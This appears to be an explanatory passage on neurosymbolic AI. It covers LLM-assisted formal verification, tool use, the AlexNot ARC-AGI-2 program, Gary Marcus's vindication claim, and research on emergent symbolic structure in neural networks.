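Formal verification has remained rare outside a few industries because writing specifications and proofs takes so much work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that would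 have made the property false.

The guarantees are narrower than the word "verified" may suggest. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover longer inputs or show that the library does everything its users want. The seL4 proof was far more ambitious, so dividing its 20 person-years by 123 would give a misleading estimate of the saving. Still, no team of people had attempted so many libraries at once.

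This is strong evidence that neural networks can reduce the work needed to use symbolic methods. Expert systems stalled largely because specialists had to spend time on each rule, and proofs had a similar problem. A language model can now do much of this work for proofs, and its mistakes do little harm because a checker rejects faulty proofs. MYCIN's team had no such checker for medical rules, so a specialist would have had to review every rule a program wrote. This approach works best in areas where symbolic methods were already strong.

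### Language models that call programs

Language models now also use symbolic programs for everyday tasks, such as multiplying 7,919 by 6,841. Developers call this tool use.

1. Instead of guessing the digits, the model writes a short line of code that multiplies the numbers.
2. The software around the model recognises the code and runs it.
3. It adds the result, 54,173,879, to the text that the model is reading, and the model uses the number in its answer.

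The same procedure works with a database, a search engine or a satisfiability solver. To plan a timetable, a model can translate the limits on teachers and rooms into constraints and let a solver find an arrangement. The solver will catch any clash among the constraints it receives, but it can't detect a constraint that the model left out. The weakest part of the process is therefore translating ordinary language into symbols, which was a knowledge engineer's job in the 1980s.

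Tool use by language models has brought symbolic programs to more people than expert systems ever reached. How much of this counts as symbolic AI depends on the definition. A solver clearly qualifies, but ordinary multiplication is older than the field, and few symbolic or neural network researchers would have called it intelligence in 1980.

### AlexNot and the ARC-AGI puzzles

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a 2026 paper by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, describes an attempt to learn how far a program can get without a neural network. Case and Danger named the program AlexNot, a joke on AlexNet, and tested it on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle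 has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and there are too few examples for ordinary network training.

AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. If the hidden rule is to flip the grid from left to right, a program could reproduce the examples by storing every coloured square, but it would be long and couldn't solve the new grid. A program that flips any grid is much shorter and solves the puzzle. AlexNot makes new candidates by changing and recombining the better ones, and simple pattern-matchers based on ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. A person can read the final program.

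It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120, using 30 seconds of processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the contest's organisers, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

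| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public evaluation set | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | Private evaluation set, 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% | Within the contest's hardware limit |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Most likely the semi-private set | 95.8% | Outside the contest's hardware limit |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles. Anyone can study the public set, only the organisers can run contest entries on the private set, and they normally test commercial models on a semi-private set. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, calibrated the sets to be about equally hard, so the differences between them can't explain a gap of more than 80 points. Those differences matter more when scores are close. Case and Danger put AlexNot level with the third-placed system of 2025, which scored 12.6% according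 to ARC Prize, but that system was tested on hidden puzzles, while AlexNot's designers could have looked at theirs. The change of puzzles may also explain part of the gain from 24.0% to 31.53%.

AlexNot's advantage is its cost, which is less than a five-thousandth of the contest's budget per puzzle. Its result is impressive for 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, and it shows that symbolic search can find some rules nobody gave it, but not that the search would approach Astra's score with more time. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that AI should be more symbolic than it is, but they don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and they used Claude models to help with the code and the research. HAGeo and AlexNot are thus the best recent evidence for independence, though neither leads its field.

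### Marcus's claim of vindication

Gary Marcus thinks the hybrid systems have proved him right. In an April 2026 post, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he said that advance was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He pointed to a 3,167-line block in its leaked source code, with 486 branching points nested up to 12 levels deep, and said the pioneers of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once as their own kind of program. He argued that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and called this a "massive vindication" of his 25 years of advocacy. The post also lists AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and any language model that runs code as neurosymbolic successes.

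Marcus is right that the most useful AI products are no longer bare neural networks, and that Hinton was wrong to dismiss combinations of networks and symbolic methods. But the definition of neurosymbolic AI is very wide. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church", and a reader commenting on Marcus's post noted that simple text matching had surrounded OpenAI's models since GPT-3. If ordinary code around a network makes the whole system neurosymbolic, almost every neural network ever sold would qualify, including the ones that read cheques in the 1990s. Unlike MYCIN's rules, the branches in a coding agent mostly settle when to call the model, which commands to allow and what to display, while the knowledge of programming comes from the network.

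The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, a newer series of small interactive games, allow a rough comparison between gains from better models and gains from the software around them. When ARC Prize launched the puzzles in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The adapted software therefore added about 30 points, which supports Marcus's view that the software around the network matters a good deal, but better models added about 70 with the test software unchanged.

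*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, another post by Marcus, cited an experiment by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz, whose hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than its purely neural rival. Marcus acknowledged that its designers had built it for one purpose and that the approach is "not a panacea". Such efficiency would be a good reason to adopt hybrids even where a large network can do the job alone. But special-purpose systems have the same weakness as expert systems, because somebody must design a new one for each task.

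### Absorbed into deep learning

The same facts fit a less flattering account, in which deep-learning companies have taken over symbolic tools and kept their own paradigm. Avigad described something like this from the symbolic side in early 2025. He said that the phrase "AI for mathematics" had come to cover both traditions, and that he and his colleagues could "breathe a sigh of relief" and benefit from the enthusiasm for AI, at least for the time being, but would still have to show that symbolic methods had an important role.

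The way people build these systems supports this account. In AlphaProof, the Putnam provers and the 123-library project, neural networks propose the steps and a symbolic program checks them. The systems improve mostly because developers train better networks, though AlphaGeometry2's faster symbolic engine is an exception. The developers also publish as machine-learning researchers and work for companies that spend most of their computing budgets on neural networks. Even the program that won the satisfiability track of the 2026 solver competition came from a coding agent.

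Some leading researchers object to even this limited use of symbolic methods. Scientific American quotes LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and Sutton as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". LeCun's objection has some merit for designs that put logic inside a network, because training needs every part to respond smoothly to small changes. It has less merit for AlphaProof, which keeps Lean outside the network and uses only the results of its proof checks.

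AlphaProof also fits Sutton's advice fairly well, since it relies on search and learning, the two methods he said would scale. Lean's rules define what counts as a proof, as the rules of chess define a win, but they do not tell the network how to find one. Sutton's warning applies better to knowledge about how to solve problems, such as HAGeo's preference for points where lines meet. On HAGeo's benchmark, a larger network has already overtaken it.

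Marcus and those who speak of absorption partly disagree about who deserves the credit, which no experiment can decide. They also disagree about where money and effort will go. Marcus thinks companies will see that adding symbolic parts brings better returns than scaling. So far they have done both, but spent far more on scaling. That fits absorption better, although the spending reflects what companies believed when they ordered their chips. Absorption can still benefit symbolic researchers. Lean has more users than ever, and companies adopted it because it solved a problem for them, as the impact-area argument would predict.

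### Symbols inside trained networks

Both accounts treat symbols as something people add to a network from outside. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, asked whether networks develop symbols on their own. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* begins with a problem about word order. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). If the network added the lists for the two nouns, it would get (4, 3) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the sum would not show who was chasing whom.

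Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It ties each word (the filler) to its position in the sentence (the role) before adding anything up. In the simplest version, each role has its own column.

| Sentence | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

In the general version each role r is a list of numbers too, and the pair f ⊗ r is a grid of every number in the filler f multiplied by every number in r. The full representation is

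W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where Σ adds up all the pairs, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. This scrambling means that nobody could see the columns by looking at the raw numbers, even though the structure is still there.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks follow this formula:

1. They chose a set of roles for a task, such as "subject" or "adjective describing the object".
2. They adjusted f, r, W and b until the formula matched the network's internal numbers as closely as possible.
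3. They replaced the network's numbers with the formula's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

The structure appeared in small networks that reorder letters and in seven large language models. The most detailed test used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of grammar exercise. Replacing the model's own numbers with the formula's lowered its accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points.

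They could also edit the model's internal representation of a sentence it had read. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the numbers for "polite" in the object's role and added the numbers for "polite" in the subject's role. The model then continued as if the sentence had been about polite economists. Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit worked 90.3% of the time on average. The formula also predicted combinations that they had left out when fitting it, which it could not have done if the network stored each pairing of word and position separately.

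This evidence shows more than a resemblance, because changing the supposed symbols changed the network's behaviour. However, McCoy and colleagues picked tasks that people have always described in symbols, used sentences from simple templates, and specified which roles their procedure should look for. They did not explain how the network computes these representations. Smolensky has a long-standing interest in the formula, but the tests could easily have gone against it. Several sets of roles did fail, including one with 729 roles, while a successful set had 21.

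McCoy and colleagues think networks come close to being symbol systems without quite becoming them, so they don't claim that the symbolic side was right all along. They suggest that the looseness may help with the parts of language that don't follow strict rules. One of their measurements supports the idea that the match is imperfect. They trained a separate program to reconstruct whole sentences from the numbers GPT-OSS stores at the full stop. It got 71% of complicated sentences exactly right from the model's own numbers, but 96% from the formula's tidier version.

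If symbols exist as patterns across many numbers, large networks are weaker counterexamples to Newell and Simon's hypothesis than their unreadable weights made them seem. The finding also favours LeCun over Marcus in their dispute about whether designers have to build symbols in, because nobody built them into these networks. However, the networks learned from text written by people who use symbols.

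McCoy and colleagues also describe a weakness that hand-built symbols might still fix. In earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. A symbolic grammar would avoid this problem because it lets any noun fill either role. McCoy and colleagues suspect that networks may build this kind of structure only for combinations that appeared in training. Language models also train on orders of magnitude more text than a child hears, so a program with built-in roles might learn the same skills from much less data.
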